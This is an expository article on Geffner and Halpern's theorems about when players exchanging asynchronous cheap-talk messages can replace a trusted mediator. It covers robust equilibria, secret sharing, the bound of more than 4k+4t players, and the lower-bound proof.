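# Implementing mediators with asynchronous cheap talk: the results of Ivan Geffner and Joseph Halpern

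## What does it mean to replace a mediator with talk when messages can be delayed?

In game theory, a mediator is a trusted outsider who helps players coordinate. The players send the mediator private messages, the mediator follows a strategy that everyone knows, and each player gets private messages back, usually advice on what to do. With a mediator, self-interested players can sustain outcomes that they could not sustain alone. Often there is no mediator whom everyone trusts, so economists and computer scientists have asked when players can reach the same outcomes through cheap talk, which means exchanging non-binding messages that don't directly affect their payoffs before they act.

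Most of this work assumes a synchronous system, in which communication runs in rounds and every message sent in one round arrives by the next. Halpern (2022), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory: Fault Tolerance and Implementation with Cheap Talk*, objects that many real systems, such as markets and the internet, have no rounds. An asynchronous system has no common clock, and every message eventually arrives but may take arbitrarily long. Ivan Geffner and Joseph Halpern, at first with Ittai Abraham and Danny Dolev, found that much of the theory still holds in asynchronous systems but requires more players. If up to k players may collude for gain and up to t others may do anything, more than 4k+4t players are enough, whereas a synchronous system needs only more than 3k+3t.

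### What a mediator adds

The game of Chicken shows the benefit in its smallest form. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can yield or dare. These are the payoffs that Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses, with the row driver's payoff first:

| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Row dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

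The game has three Nash equilibria, strategy profiles in which no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In two of them, one driver dares and gets 7 while the other yields and gets 2. In the third, each driver yields with probability 2/3. Yielding then earns an average of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, or about 4.67, and daring earns the same, 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, so neither driver gains by switching. The drivers crash with probability 1/9.

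Now suppose a mediator draws one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only that driver's own part. A driver who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "yield", so daring gives 7 and yielding gives 6. A driver who hears "yield" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard "yield" or "dare". Obeying then averages (6 + 2)/2 = 4, while daring averages (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5. Both drivers therefore obey, and each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. Aumann calls such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium, and notes that the payoff pair (5, 5) lies outside everything the players could get by randomising among the Nash equilibria, for example by tossing a coin that both can see.

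The mediator's advice works because it is private. If both drivers saw the whole draw, then whenever it came up "both yield", each would know that the other was about to yield, and would dare. Any replacement for the mediator must therefore give the players correlated advice without revealing to any of them what the others were told. Two drivers would struggle to do this on their own, and most of the theorems require more players. As Geffner and Halpern (2023) recount in *Communication Games, Sequential Equilibrium, and Mediators*, Françoise Forges and Imre Bárány showed in the early 1990s that four players suffice if nobody colludes.

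### The games and the deviators

A precise definition of replacement compares three games. In the underlying game, each player privately learns a type (an input drawn from a commonly known distribution), all players choose actions simultaneously, and the payoffs depend on the types and actions. The mediator game adds private messages before players act in the underlying game. Honest players write only to the mediator, while deviators may also write to one another. The cheap-talk game has no mediator, and every pair of players has a private channel on which the receiver always knows who the sender is. In both extended games, each player makes at most one move in the underlying game, and the messages do not directly affect payoffs.

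Unlike the mediator, players have payoffs and may deviate, so once they have to do the mediator's work, it matters a great deal how many of them might misbehave and why.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but even two players may gain by deviating together. Geffner and Halpern show this with a small game. Each of n players picks 0 or 1. If at least n−1 of them pick 0, everyone gets 0. If two or more pick 1, those players get 1 each and everyone else gets −1. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switches alone still gets 0, but two players who switch together get 1 each.

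A strategy profile is *k-resilient* if no coalition of up to k players can find a joint deviation that makes all its members better off, even when the members pool their private types. It is *strongly* k-resilient if no such coalition can find a joint deviation that makes even one member better off. The strong version matters when one party controls the coalition. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, mention a player who has hijacked several network nodes, or who can pay the others to cooperate.

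Coalition members must also be able to talk during the game, as an example from the same three authors shows. Players 3 and 4 can each pass for a payoff of 1 or bet on player 1's secret type, which pays 5 if the bet is right and −5 if it is wrong. Players 1 and 2 share in the results. If nobody can talk, the equilibrium in which everyone passes withstands coalitions of three, but a single private message from player 1 to player 3 is enough to break it. Such an equilibrium would be unlikely to survive once talk replaces the mediator, so the definition excludes it.

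Some players do not respond to incentives in the expected way. Abraham, Dolev, Geffner and Halpern (2019), in *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk*, give the example of the file-sharing network Gnutella. By the usual reasoning, nobody should share files there, since sharing uses bandwidth, risks a lawsuit and brings the sharer nothing. Studies found that almost 70 percent of users did share nothing, but that the top 1 percent of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. These unusual users were generous, but others might be destructive, and a designer who does not know their payoffs cannot tell in advance. A profile is *t-immune* if no group of up to t players can lower the payoff of anyone outside the group.

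A *(k,t)-robust equilibrium* must be t-immune, and it must remain k-resilient no matter what up to t other players do. This is stronger than requiring t-immunity and k-resilience separately, as the 0/1 game shows. With three or more players, "everyone picks 0" is 1-resilient. It is also 1-immune, because a single player picking 1 leaves everyone's payoff at 0. But if one unpredictable player does pick 1, any other player can raise their own payoff from 0 to 1 by also picking 1, so the profile is not (1,1)-robust.

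### What was known with a common clock

Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006) introduced these notions in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*. They showed that in a synchronous system with n > 3k+3t players, cheap talk can replace the mediator in any (k,t)-robust equilibrium. The players need not know one another's payoffs, and the talk ends within a fixed number of rounds. The bound essentially follows from adding payoffs to a cryptographic protocol that Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson published in 1988. Their protocol was for secure computation, in which participants jointly compute a function of their private inputs and reveal nothing beyond the output.

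Fewer players are enough, n > 2k+3t, if in addition the payoffs of the rational players are known and the game has a punishment strategy, meaning actions by which the remaining players can leave up to k+t deviators worse off than in the equilibrium. The talk then has a finite expected length but no fixed limit. These conditions reduce only the multiple of k in the bound, which makes sense because a threat works only on players whose payoffs are known.

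Abraham, Dolev and Halpern proved in 2008 that neither bound can be improved. If n ≤ 3k+3t and either known payoffs or a punishment strategy is missing, talk cannot replace some mediators. Even when both conditions hold, no protocol with a bounded number of rounds works for every game in that range. If n ≤ 2k+3t, the two conditions together are not enough to guarantee even approximately what the mediator offers.

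With one rational deviator and no strangers, four players suffice in general and three suffice with punishment. With one rational deviator and one stranger, the numbers rise to seven and six, and with five players some games have an equilibrium that talk cannot even approximate. The other impossibility results here likewise show only that talk cannot reach some equilibrium at a given number of players. Many other equilibria may be easy to reach by talk with fewer players.

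### What changes when messages can be late

The synchronous protocols rely heavily on the clock, because it lets players conclude that someone sent nothing if no message from them has arrived by the end of the round. Without a clock, players can't tell whether someone has sent nothing or their message is delayed.

When messages can be delayed, honest participants cannot always wait to hear from everyone. Suppose up to t of the n participants may be malicious and stay silent forever. The honest ones must be prepared to go ahead after hearing from n−t, or they might never finish. But the t they have not heard from may all be honest and merely slow. As Geffner and Halpern (2021) explain in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, whoever controls the delays can therefore exclude the inputs of up to t honest participants. No such attack exists in a synchronous system.

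Deviators can also wait and react to what others send. In *Communication Games, Sequential Equilibrium, and Mediators*, Geffner and Halpern borrow an example from Tim Roughgarden about online second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A seller who sees a new top bid can immediately place a fake bid just below it, raising the price at no cost. If all the bids arrived together, the seller would have to choose the fake bid without knowing the top one.

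In the model of Abraham, Dolev, Geffner and Halpern, one entity, which they call the environment or the scheduler, controls all delays. At each step the scheduler picks which player moves next and which waiting messages reach that player just beforehand. It must eventually deliver every message and eventually give another turn to every player who is still in the game. It is otherwise unrestricted, and the proofs assume the worst case. Malicious players can in effect signal to the scheduler, so the analysis treats them and the scheduler as a single adversary.

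Unpredictable message delays make equilibrium harder to define. Whether a player gains by deviating depends on expected payoffs, which require a probability for everything uncertain. Types have a commonly known distribution, but delays do not, and Abraham and his co-authors saw no credible way to supply one. They instead used *ex post equilibrium*. Fixing the scheduler's strategy gives an ordinary game with known probabilities, and a strategy profile is an ex post equilibrium if it is an equilibrium in that game for every scheduler strategy. The definitions of resilience, immunity and robustness also add the condition "for every scheduler". This standard is demanding because even a coalition that knew the scheduler's strategy in advance must have no profitable deviation. Abraham and his co-authors consider it the closest thing to Nash equilibrium that an asynchronous setting allows, and show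 by example that players with a mediator can often meet it.

The talk may also never end. Players may exchange messages forever (livelock), or some may wait forever for a message that a deviator never sent (deadlock), and in either case they never act in the underlying game. Payoffs depend on everybody's action, so the model must specify what happens when a player doesn't act. One solution is a *default move*, an action that the rules of the game assign to a player who never makes a move, possibly depending on the player's type. The other goes back to Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart and resembles a *will*. Each player's strategy specifies which action to take if the talk goes on forever, given everything that the player has seen, and one can imagine an executor who carries it out.

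Wills and default moves differ in whether the player or the game controls the move, and which is more natural depends on the application. Wills suit situations where somebody could actually carry out the instruction. In a game version of Byzantine agreement, the classic problem of getting computers to agree on a value when some of them are faulty, the authors think a default fits better, since an agent whom an attacker has kept from ever deciding should not get to decide afterwards. The choice made no difference to the results in the synchronous theory, but in the asynchronous theory it can change the number of players required, because a will can contain a punishment and a default move usually does not.

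### When talk counts as a replacement

With a clock, a strategy profile turns each combination of types into a probability distribution over actions, and the talk implements the mediator if it yields the same distribution as the mediator for every combination. Without a clock, the distribution also depends on the scheduler, so the same profile can yield different distributions for the same combination of types.

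Geffner and Halpern (2019), in *Security in Asynchronous Interactive Systems*, illustrate this with two agents and a simple mediator. Each agent sends its input to the mediator, which forwards the first input it receives to both agents, and both output what they get. If agent 1 has input 0 and agent 2 has input 1, both output 0 when agent 1's message arrives first and 1 when agent 2's does. A scheduler that randomises can produce any mixture of these two outcomes, but no scheduler can make one agent output 0 and the other 1. So even with honest agents and fixed inputs, there is a set of distributions to reproduce rather than a single one.

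*Implementation* therefore requires that the set of distributions the talk can yield, over all schedulers, be exactly the set the mediator could yield over all schedulers. *Weak implementation* requires only that everything the talk yields could also have happened with the mediator. Suppose the two agents drop the mediator and agree that agent 1 sends its input to agent 2 and both output it. This is a weak implementation, because the mediator could have produced the same result by hearing from agent 1 first. It is not an implementation, because the agents never choose agent 2's input, which the mediator would choose if it heard from agent 2 first.

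The weak version is enough for security alone, because it ensures that anything bad that can happen without the mediator could also have happened with it. But it allows some protocols that nobody would accept as replacements. In the 2021 version of the security paper, Geffner and Halpern imagine a legislature voting remotely on a bill that needs the support of 90 percent, where a missing vote counts against. A protocol in which nobody sends anything and everyone outputs "rejected" passes the standard test for secure computation against a quarter of the members, because the scheduler could have delayed a quarter of the votes, and then the bill would have failed however the members voted. The test gives the adversary complete control over delays. Real delays may be random or partly controlled by honest participants, and then outcomes that would be common with the mediator never occur without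 it.

In the full version, the players must reproduce every effect that timing could have had on the mediator. To do this, they must in some way build the scheduler's possible behaviours into their own conversation, which makes the talk very long for some of the results. Abraham, Dolev, Geffner and Halpern add that a weak implementation is sometimes preferable, since it may reproduce only the effects of "good" schedulers. They also define an approximate version, ε-implementation, in which each distribution that can arise with the mediator must be within a total distance of ε of one that can arise with cheap talk, and vice versa.

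The papers differ slightly on this point. The formal definition in Geffner and Halpern's lower-bounds paper requires only that each scheduler for the talk have a counterpart for the mediator, which is the weak direction, although they describe the definition in terms of equal sets. The discrepancy doesn't affect an impossibility result, because ruling out the weak version also rules out the full one.

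### The four papers

The asynchronous theory is spread over four papers. Abraham, Dolev, Geffner and Halpern presented *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* at the ACM Symposium on Principles of Distributed Computing in Toronto in 2019; it establishes how many players are enough to replace the mediator. Geffner and Halpern's companion paper, *Security in Asynchronous Interactive Systems*, appeared as a preprint in 2019 and in the SSS conference proceedings in 2021. It determines whether participants can simulate any interaction with a mediator, in both directions, when some of them are malicious. Their lower-bounds paper, a 2021 preprint published in the *Journal of the ACM* in April 2023, determines whether fewer players could be enough. *Communication Games, Sequential Equilibrium, and Mediators*, a 2023 preprint published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2024, examines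 whether the equilibrium can hold even after a player has deviated. Geffner's doctoral thesis, *Implementing Mediators with Cheap Talk* (2021), brings the four lines of work together.

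## How do the players do the mediator's work, and how many are needed?

More than 4k+4t players can replace a mediator exactly, and more than 3k+3t can do it with a small error. Abraham and colleagues prove both theorems assuming only that the mediator game has a limit on the number of messages. Neither theorem requires a punishment strategy.

In the exact theorem, the designer builds the cheap-talk protocol from the strategies that the players and the mediator follow in the mediator game, without using the payoffs. The same protocol works for every payoff function under which the original strategies were a (k,t)-robust equilibrium. In the theorem with error, the designer picks any ε > 0 and gets an ε-implementation. No coalition of up to k players can deviate so that every member gains ε or more, and no group of up to t players who behave arbitrarily can lower anyone else's payoff by ε or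 more. For this theorem, the designer needs to know a number M such that all payoffs lie between −M/2 and M/2.

With one rational deviator and no strangers, the theorems require five players for the exact version and four for the approximate one. With one rational deviator and one stranger, they require nine and seven. Seven players also suffice for exact replacement when there is a clock, so doing without the clock means either adding k+t players or accepting a small error. Both theorems hold with wills and with default moves.

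Abraham and colleagues put the number of messages at O(nNc), meaning at most a constant times the product of n, N and c. N is the largest number of messages in any run of the mediator game, and c is the number of additions and multiplications in a circuit that computes what the mediator does. The companion paper by Geffner and Halpern, which supplies the protocol, proves a weaker bound. It applies to the expected number of messages, is linear in c but only polynomial in n and N, and covers only "responsive" mediators. Responsive mediators send messages only on their first turn or in reply to a player, and they ignore turns on which nothing happens. Geffner and Halpern have no bound for a mediator that counts its idle turns and reports the number to the players, and they conjecture that in general none exists.

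### Splitting a secret into shares

The players run the mediator jointly, so that none of them can read its memory. If a single player acted as mediator, that player would see everything and could lie. The basic tool is secret sharing, in a form that Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose five players want protection against one deviator, and do all arithmetic modulo 11, so that 13 counts as 2. To share the secret 4, the sender picks a random slope, say 3, and forms the line p(x) = 4 + 3x, whose value at x = 0 is the secret. Player i privately receives p(i):

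| Player | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 7 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

A single share reveals nothing about the secret, because exactly one line passes through the share and each possible secret, and all slopes were equally likely. Players 1 and 2 can combine their shares, 7 and 10, to find that the line rises by 3 at each step, so the secret, which is the line's value at 0, is 7 − 3 = 4. To protect against k deviators, the sender uses a random polynomial of degree k, so that k shares reveal nothing and k+1 are enough to recover the secret.

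Players can also calculate with numbers that none of them knows. Suppose another sender shares the secret 5 with the line 5 + 2x, which gives the shares 7, 9, 0, 2 and 4. If each player adds their two shares, the results are 3, 8, 2, 7 and 1. These lie on the line 9 + 5x, so the players now hold shares of 4 + 5 = 9, and nobody has learned any of the three numbers. Multiplication requires further messages, because the product of two lines is a parabola and the players must get back to a line. Additions and multiplications together can express any function on a finite set, so the players can compute shares of anything the mediator could compute.

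The players can also toss the mediator's coins. Each player shares a random bit, and they agree on a set of contributors larger than the number of possible deviators. They then add the contributors' bits modulo 2, still in shared form. At least one contributor is honest, and that player's hidden bit makes the sum random.

### Why more than four players per deviator

Deviators can lie about their shares. If player 3 reports 6 instead of 2, combining it with player 1's share of 7 gives the line 2 + 5x and the secret 2 instead of 4. The receiver therefore waits for 2k+1 shares that fit one polynomial of degree k, which in the example means three points on a line. At most k of these shares are false, so at least k+1 are true, which is enough to determine the polynomial.

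With a clock, 3k+1 players can guarantee 2k+1 good points even if k of them lie. Without a clock, *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* allows for another k players whose messages are late, so 4k+1 players are needed to guarantee the same number of good points.

Waiting for more shares doesn't always help the receiver. An honest player's share always arrives eventually, but a cheating sender can leave an honest player with no valid share to pass on. Suppose there are four players, and player 4 is a cheating sender who gives players 1 and 2 points on a line and gives player 3 nothing. Any one player might stay silent forever, so the others must accept the sharing once three players have confirmed it, and players 1, 2 and 4 do. When the secret is to be opened, player 4 goes silent. Only two good shares exist, and the third that would confirm them never arrives. With a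 fifth player, four must confirm, at least three of those four are honest, and their shares determine the line.

This is why one natural method needs more than four players per deviator. Geffner and Halpern later proved that, in general, no other method can work with fewer. The deviators' motives don't affect the sharing, so k rational players and t strangers count as k+t deviators, which gives the bound n > 4(k+t).

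### Running the mediator together

In the protocol, each player acts out their own part of the mediator game and also does a share of the mediator's work:

1. Whenever a player would send the mediator a message, the player secret-shares it among everyone instead.
2. The players agree on what the mediator has received by its next turn. For every message that anyone might have sent, they run a consensus protocol, a procedure by which honest players reach the same yes-or-no answer. A player votes yes if they have finished receiving their share of that message and no earlier turn has included it.
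3. Each player holds a share of the mediator's entire history. The players jointly add the new messages to it and apply the mediator's known strategy, which gives them shares of the updated history and of the mediator's replies.
4. The players openly work out whom each reply is for. They then send their shares of its contents to that player alone, who reconstructs the message.

The consensus step prevents players from getting stuck. A "yes" means that at least one honest player has finished receiving a share, and the sharing protocol guarantees that all the other honest players will eventually finish too. The order in which messages arrive can also affect what the mediator does, so each player submits the order they received them in, and a secure computation combines these orders into a single ranking by average position.

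The players must also decide when each simulated turn takes place. Geffner and Halpern show that a simple version, in which a player takes a simulated turn at every real turn, fails. Suppose the mediator sends everyone a "stop" message on its first turn, and each player outputs 1 if this message arrives before their own first turn and 0 otherwise. With a real mediator, everyone outputs 1 if the scheduler lets the mediator go first. In the simple version this can't happen, because computing the mediator's first message takes several real turns, and the player who moves first has already output 0 by then.

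To fix this, each player sends themselves "proceed" messages and takes their next simulated turn only when one arrives. A second series of these messages controls when the player works on the mediator's turns. The scheduler can delay both kinds like any other message, so it can produce any order of simulated turns that was possible with the mediator.

### What the older protocols left out

Many of these techniques come from work on secure computation. In 1993, Michael Ben-Or, Ran Canetti and Oded Goldreich published an exact asynchronous protocol that requires more than four participants per cheater. In 1994, Ben-Or, Boaz Kelmer and Tal Rabin reduced this to more than three, but their protocol has a small probability of error. Both protocols compute a function of the participants' inputs once. A mediator, however, may exchange many messages with the players, and its advice need not be a function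 of their inputs, as with the mediator that forwards whichever message arrives first.

The older definition of security, like weak implementation, also works in only one direction, so the legislature's protocol of sending nothing and rejecting every bill satisfies it. Geffner and Halpern show that the 1993 protocol works in both directions when it computes a single function, although its inventors did not prove this. Their new work extends the two-way guarantee to arbitrary interactions.

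Geffner and Halpern call this guarantee *bisimulation*. An adversary consists of a set of deviators, their strategies and a scheduler. A protocol t-bisimulates a mediator game if, for every set of up to t deviators, each adversary in the talk has a matching adversary in the mediator game with the same deviators, and vice versa. Two adversaries match if they produce exactly the same distribution of outputs for every combination of inputs. When there are no deviators, bisimulation is just implementation.

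For the equilibrium proof, Abraham and colleagues add a second property, *emulation*, which goes only from the talk to the mediator game but puts stricter requirements on the translation. For each scheduler in the talk, a fixed rule must translate each player's strategy for the talk into a strategy for the mediator game, regardless of what the other players do, and must translate honest play into honest play. The translation has to be independent in this way because robustness compares what a coalition gets by deviating with what it gets by being honest while the strangers behave the same way in both cases. If the strangers' translated behaviour changed with the coalition's choice, the comparison would no longer be fair.

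### Signalling to a scheduler that cannot read

The deviators and the scheduler can be treated as one adversary because, although the scheduler can't read messages, deviators can tell it what they sent by using a code. The scheduler sees who sends a message to whom, so it can count the messages a deviator sends to themselves. If the possible messages are numbered, a deviator can send message number 7 and then send themselves seven empty messages for the scheduler to count.

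The scheduler can reply to a deviator by choosing how many of the deviator's messages to themselves to deliver. Suppose there are four players, and the mediator counts as player 0. The deviator first sends themselves 25 empty messages. To report that player j₁ has sent a message to player j₂, the scheduler delivers 5j₁ + j₂ of them. For example, ten deliveries mean that player 2 has sent a message to the mediator. The deviator then sends another 25 for the next report. The deviator and the scheduler need not agree on the code beforehand, because an ex post equilibrium must hold under every scheduler, including one that happens to use this code.

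These signals have a surprising consequence. If a (k,t)-robust equilibrium has k ≥ 1, then for given types and given behaviour by the strangers, every other player's expected payoff must be the same under all schedulers. To see why, suppose a player expects more under scheduler B than under scheduler A. Now consider a third scheduler that gives this player the first turn, and then acts like B if the player sends themselves a message and like A if not. Under this scheduler the player gains by sending the message, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium. (If the strategies already call for such a message, a different signal does the same job.)

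A race to send the mediator a message can fail this test. Each of n players sends the mediator an empty message, the mediator announces whose message came first, and everyone plays the action with that player's number. The player whose number is played most often gets 1, and the rest get 0. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* considers a scheduler that gives priority to anyone who sends two messages and otherwise delivers messages in random order. If everyone follows the rules, each player wins with probability 1/n. If only one player sends a second message, that player is certain to win, so following the rules is not even a Nash equilibrium.

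The scheduler may influence what the players do, as long as it doesn't change their expected payoffs. For example, if everyone got a payoff of 1 whenever all the actions matched, the scheduler would still choose the winning number, but nobody would have a reason to send a second message.

A similar argument applies to the strangers. Since nobody knows their motives, robustness must allow for a stranger who does whatever a rational player asks. If some behaviour by the strangers would raise a rational player's expected payoff, that player could gain by asking for it. So a (k,t)-robust equilibrium with k ≥ 1 ensures that strangers can't raise a rational player's expected payoff, whereas t-immunity alone only ensures that they can't lower it.

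### Why deviating does not pay

Geffner and Halpern show how players who deviate in the talk could produce the same results in the mediator game. The deviators and the scheduler simulate a version of the talk in which every honest player has input 0. The honest players' real inputs may not be 0, but the few shares that the deviators receive have the same distribution whatever the secrets are. Only three things could distinguish the simulated talk from a real one: how many messages each honest player shares, whom the mediator's replies are for, and what the replies to the deviators contain. The deviators and the scheduler observe all three in the mediator game and copy them into the simulation.

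Whenever a deviator shares a message in the imaginary talk, the honest players' shares determine its value, and the deviator sends that value to the real mediator. At the end, the deviators output whatever they would have output in the talk. So they can achieve with the mediator anything they could achieve by misusing the shares.

The proof of equilibrium now takes four steps. Let K be a coalition of up to k rational players and T a group of up to t strangers. Fix a scheduler for the cheap talk.

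1. If K and T both deviate in the talk, emulation gives the same expected payoffs as when they play their translated strategies with the mediator, under some scheduler A.
2. With the mediator the strategies are a robust equilibrium, so at least one member of K would do no worse under A by being honest while T plays the same translated strategies. (For strong robustness, this holds for every member.)
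3. That member's expected payoff from honesty would be the same under any other scheduler B.
4. If only T deviates in the talk, emulation again gives the same expected payoffs as with the mediator, under some scheduler. Take this one as B.

That member therefore gains nothing from the coalition's deviation in the talk. The third step is necessary because the translation may produce different schedulers depending on whether K deviates. A similar argument shows that the talk is t-immune. The proof never uses the actual payoffs, so one protocol works for all of them. The chance that honest players wait forever is zero, so it doesn't matter whether wills or default moves apply.

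In the version with error, the first and last steps hold only approximately. If each translation goes wrong with probability at most ε′, it changes an expected payoff by at most ε′M, so a coalition can gain at most 2ε′M by deviating. With payoffs between −5 and 5, M is 10, so a tolerance of ε = 0.1 allows any ε′ below 0.1/(2 × 10) = 0.005. If payoffs had no known limit, a coalition might gain a great deal from even a very rare failure, and the designer could not choose ε′ in advance. The same small error includes the chance that the talk never ends, so wills and default moves again give the same result.

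## Why are exactly four players per deviator too few?

The exact protocol needs more than 4(k+t) players, and Geffner and Halpern proved that no protocol works in general with fewer. For every n with k+t+1 < n ≤ 4(k+t), some n-player game has a (k,t)-robust equilibrium with a mediator that no (k,t)-robust equilibrium without one implements. The same is true of strongly robust equilibria. So three or four players are too few in general when there is one rational deviator and no strangers, and four to eight are too few when there is one of each.

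Some games may need far fewer players. For instance, players can do without a mediator who always recommends the same actions. The theorem also does not apply to the approximate version, and games with a punishment strategy sometimes need fewer players than the general bound.

For the upper part of this range, above 3k+3t players, the proof links mediators to secure computation. Geffner and Halpern show that four agents, one of whom may cheat, can't securely compute a majority vote. They then construct a game in which replacing the mediator would require the players to compute that vote securely.

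### Fooling two agents at once

Four agents each hold a private bit and want to know the majority bit, with ties counting as 1. One of them may cheat. Because that agent might stay silent forever, the others must be able to finish with only three inputs. A secure protocol must give all honest agents the same answer, which must be the majority bit among at least three inputs. One of those inputs may be the cheater's lie. The cheater must learn nothing beyond the answer and whose inputs counted.

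So if everyone is honest and only one agent holds 0, the answer must be 1, because any three of the inputs include at least two 1s. If all the honest agents hold 0, the answer must be 0, because any three inputs include at least two 0s, whatever the cheater submits.

Suppose a secure protocol exists. The scheduler gives agents 1, 2 and 3 turns in rotation, delivers their waiting messages before each turn, and holds agent 4 back. Since agent 4 might be the cheater, the other three must finish without it. For some number N, there is a positive probability that all three have answered after N turns each. The scheduler lets agent 4 move only after those turns, which still satisfies the rule that everyone eventually gets a turn.

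In a run A, the inputs are (1,0,1,1) and agents 1, 2 and 3 all answer 1. The answer would have been the same if agents 2 and 3 had held each other's inputs, so agent 1 must not be able to rule this out. So there must be a run B, with inputs (1,1,0,1), in which agent 1 sees exactly what it saw in A. Agent 2 holds 1 in B, and it must likewise be unable to rule out that agents 1 and 3 held each other's inputs. This gives a run C, with inputs (0,1,1,1), in which agent 2 sees exactly what it saw in B.

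| Run | Inputs of agents 1–4 | Who sees the same as in another run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 1, 1 | |
| B | 1, 1, 0, 1 | Agent 1 sees the same as in A |
| C | 0, 1, 1, 1 | Agent 2 sees the same as in B |
| Attack | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Agent 1 sees the same as in C, and agent 2 the same as in A |

Agents 1 and 2 each see the messages between them, so their conversation is the same in A as in B, and the same in B as in C. It is therefore the same in A and C, even though each agent's input differs between those two runs.

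Now suppose all four agents hold 0 and agent 3 cheats. It sends agent 1 the messages it sent agent 1 in run C, and agent 2 the messages it sent agent 2 in run A. Agent 1 holds 0, as in C, and agent 2 holds 0, as in A. With positive probability, their coin tosses also match those runs. Then neither can notice anything wrong, because the messages they send each other fit both runs. Both answer 1, although the only permissible answer is 0. Agent 2's mistake alone would be enough for the contradiction.

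The probability of this coincidence may be tiny, but exact security allows no probability of a wrong answer at all.

The same argument works for larger numbers. Suppose there are n agents and m possible cheaters, with 3m < n ≤ 4m. Divide the agents into four groups of at most m, and let each group act as one agent. Group 3 cheats, and the scheduler delays group 4. For example, eight agents with two possible cheaters form four pairs. A ninth agent would not fit into any pair, so the attack would no longer work.

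### Why an equilibrium need not keep secrets

This doesn't yet prove anything about mediators. A natural next step is a game that rewards deviators whenever the honest players give conflicting or impossible answers. A mediator can collect the inputs and announce the majority. In any equilibrium that replaces the mediator, the honest players must then compute a correct answer, but the game doesn't make them keep their inputs secret.

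For example, if there are enough players, they could run a secure protocol and immediately afterwards broadcast all their inputs. They would still take the same actions as with the mediator, and nobody could profit from the broadcast, because the payoffs don't reward knowing other people's inputs. This protocol is an equilibrium that implements the mediator, but it isn't a secure computation. The four-agent argument relies on secrecy, so it doesn't apply to protocols like this one.

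Geffner and Halpern solve this by making the secrets valuable. In their game, each player's action includes the answer and an optional guess at everyone's inputs, which honest players leave blank. Let p be the probability that a coalition guesses correctly if it knows only the answer, whose inputs counted, and its own members' inputs. A correct guess adds 1/p − 1 to each member's payoff, and a wrong guess subtracts 1. Without extra information, the expected gain from guessing is p(1/p − 1) − (1 − p) = 0.

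For example, suppose four players hold random bits, and a single deviator who holds 0 learns that the majority of all four inputs is 1. At least two of the other three players must then hold 1, which leaves four equally likely combinations, so the deviator guesses the right one with probability p = 1/4. A correct guess wins 3 and a wrong one loses 1, so the average gain from guessing is 3/4 − 3/4 = 0. If leaked information ruled out two of the combinations, the deviator would guess correctly half the time and gain 3/2 − 1/2 = 1 on average.

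In general, a coalition that can guess correctly with probability q expects to gain q/p − 1, so in an equilibrium q can't exceed p for any possible guess. The probabilities add up to 1 with or without a leak, so if none is higher than before, none is lower either, which means the coalition has learned nothing extra.

### Complications in the guessing game

The value of p depends on who belongs to the coalition, because two players who pool their inputs have less to guess. But a player who secretly shares their own input with a partner and otherwise plays honestly looks like an honest player. To identify the coalition, the game rewards guesses only if exactly k+t players guess and all their guesses match.

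Players can also learn more by lying about their inputs. Suppose the function outputs 1 only if everyone's input is 0. A player with input 1 who tells the truth learns nothing, because the output is 0 whatever the others hold. By claiming to have 0, the player finds out whether all the others have 0. To calculate p correctly, the game must use the players' claimed inputs. The mediator therefore gives each player secret shares of these inputs, which the players include in their actions. The payoffs can then depend on the claimed inputs without any coalition of k+t players learning them.

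If there are only strangers (k = 0), rewarding the guessers doesn't help the proof, because immunity concerns harm to others. Players therefore also label themselves good, rational or malicious. If none of the guessers claims to be rational, the other players receive the payoffs with the signs reversed, so they lose 1/p − 1 when the guess is correct and gain 1 when it is wrong. A leak would then let strangers lower the honest players' expected payoffs. Similar rules reward or punish everyone when the honest players' answers don't fit a secure computation.

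### Security against coalitions of exactly one size

Because the game rewards only coalitions of exactly k+t players, it doesn't deter smaller coalitions from learning secrets. It therefore enforces only what Geffner and Halpern call *strict* secure computation, which protects only against coalitions of exactly m cheaters, rather than against every coalition of up to m as ordinary secure computation does.

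Protection against the largest coalitions does not always cover smaller ones. Geffner and Halpern give an example for any m > 1 and n > 4m. The agents compute a function whose output contains encrypted shares of each agent's secret bit. Each agent can decrypt only their own shares, any m agents can combine theirs to recover every bit, and fewer than m can't. Afterwards, the agents whose inputs counted broadcast their bits. A coalition of m could already work these bits out from the output, so it learns nothing new from the broadcast, but a smaller coalition learns bits it should not know. The protocol is therefore strictly secure but not secure in the ordinary sense.

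Geffner and Halpern noticed a related notion, *weak* secure computation, because of an ambiguity in Ben-Or, Canetti and Goldreich's 1993 definition of secure computation. That definition compares a real run with an ideal one in which a trusted party does the computing, but doesn't specify that the cheaters must be the same in both. In the weak version, the ideal run may have extra cheaters, up to a total of m. Geffner and Halpern prove that weak and strict security are equivalent.

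The majority-voting argument also has to work for strict security, which doesn't directly cover runs without cheaters, such as run A. Geffner and Halpern handle such runs by treating an agent who follows the protocol as the cheater. In run A, they can choose agent 2, who holds the only 0. At least two of the inputs that count must then be 1s from the honest agents, so the honest agents must answer 1. Treating a different agent as the cheater then shows that agent 2 must give the same answer as the others. The secrecy steps already have agent 1 or agent 2 as the only possible cheater, so they need no change.

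If talk could replace the mediator in the guessing game, the players could compute the majority with strict security, which is impossible. This proves the theorem for 3(k+t) < n ≤ 4(k+t).

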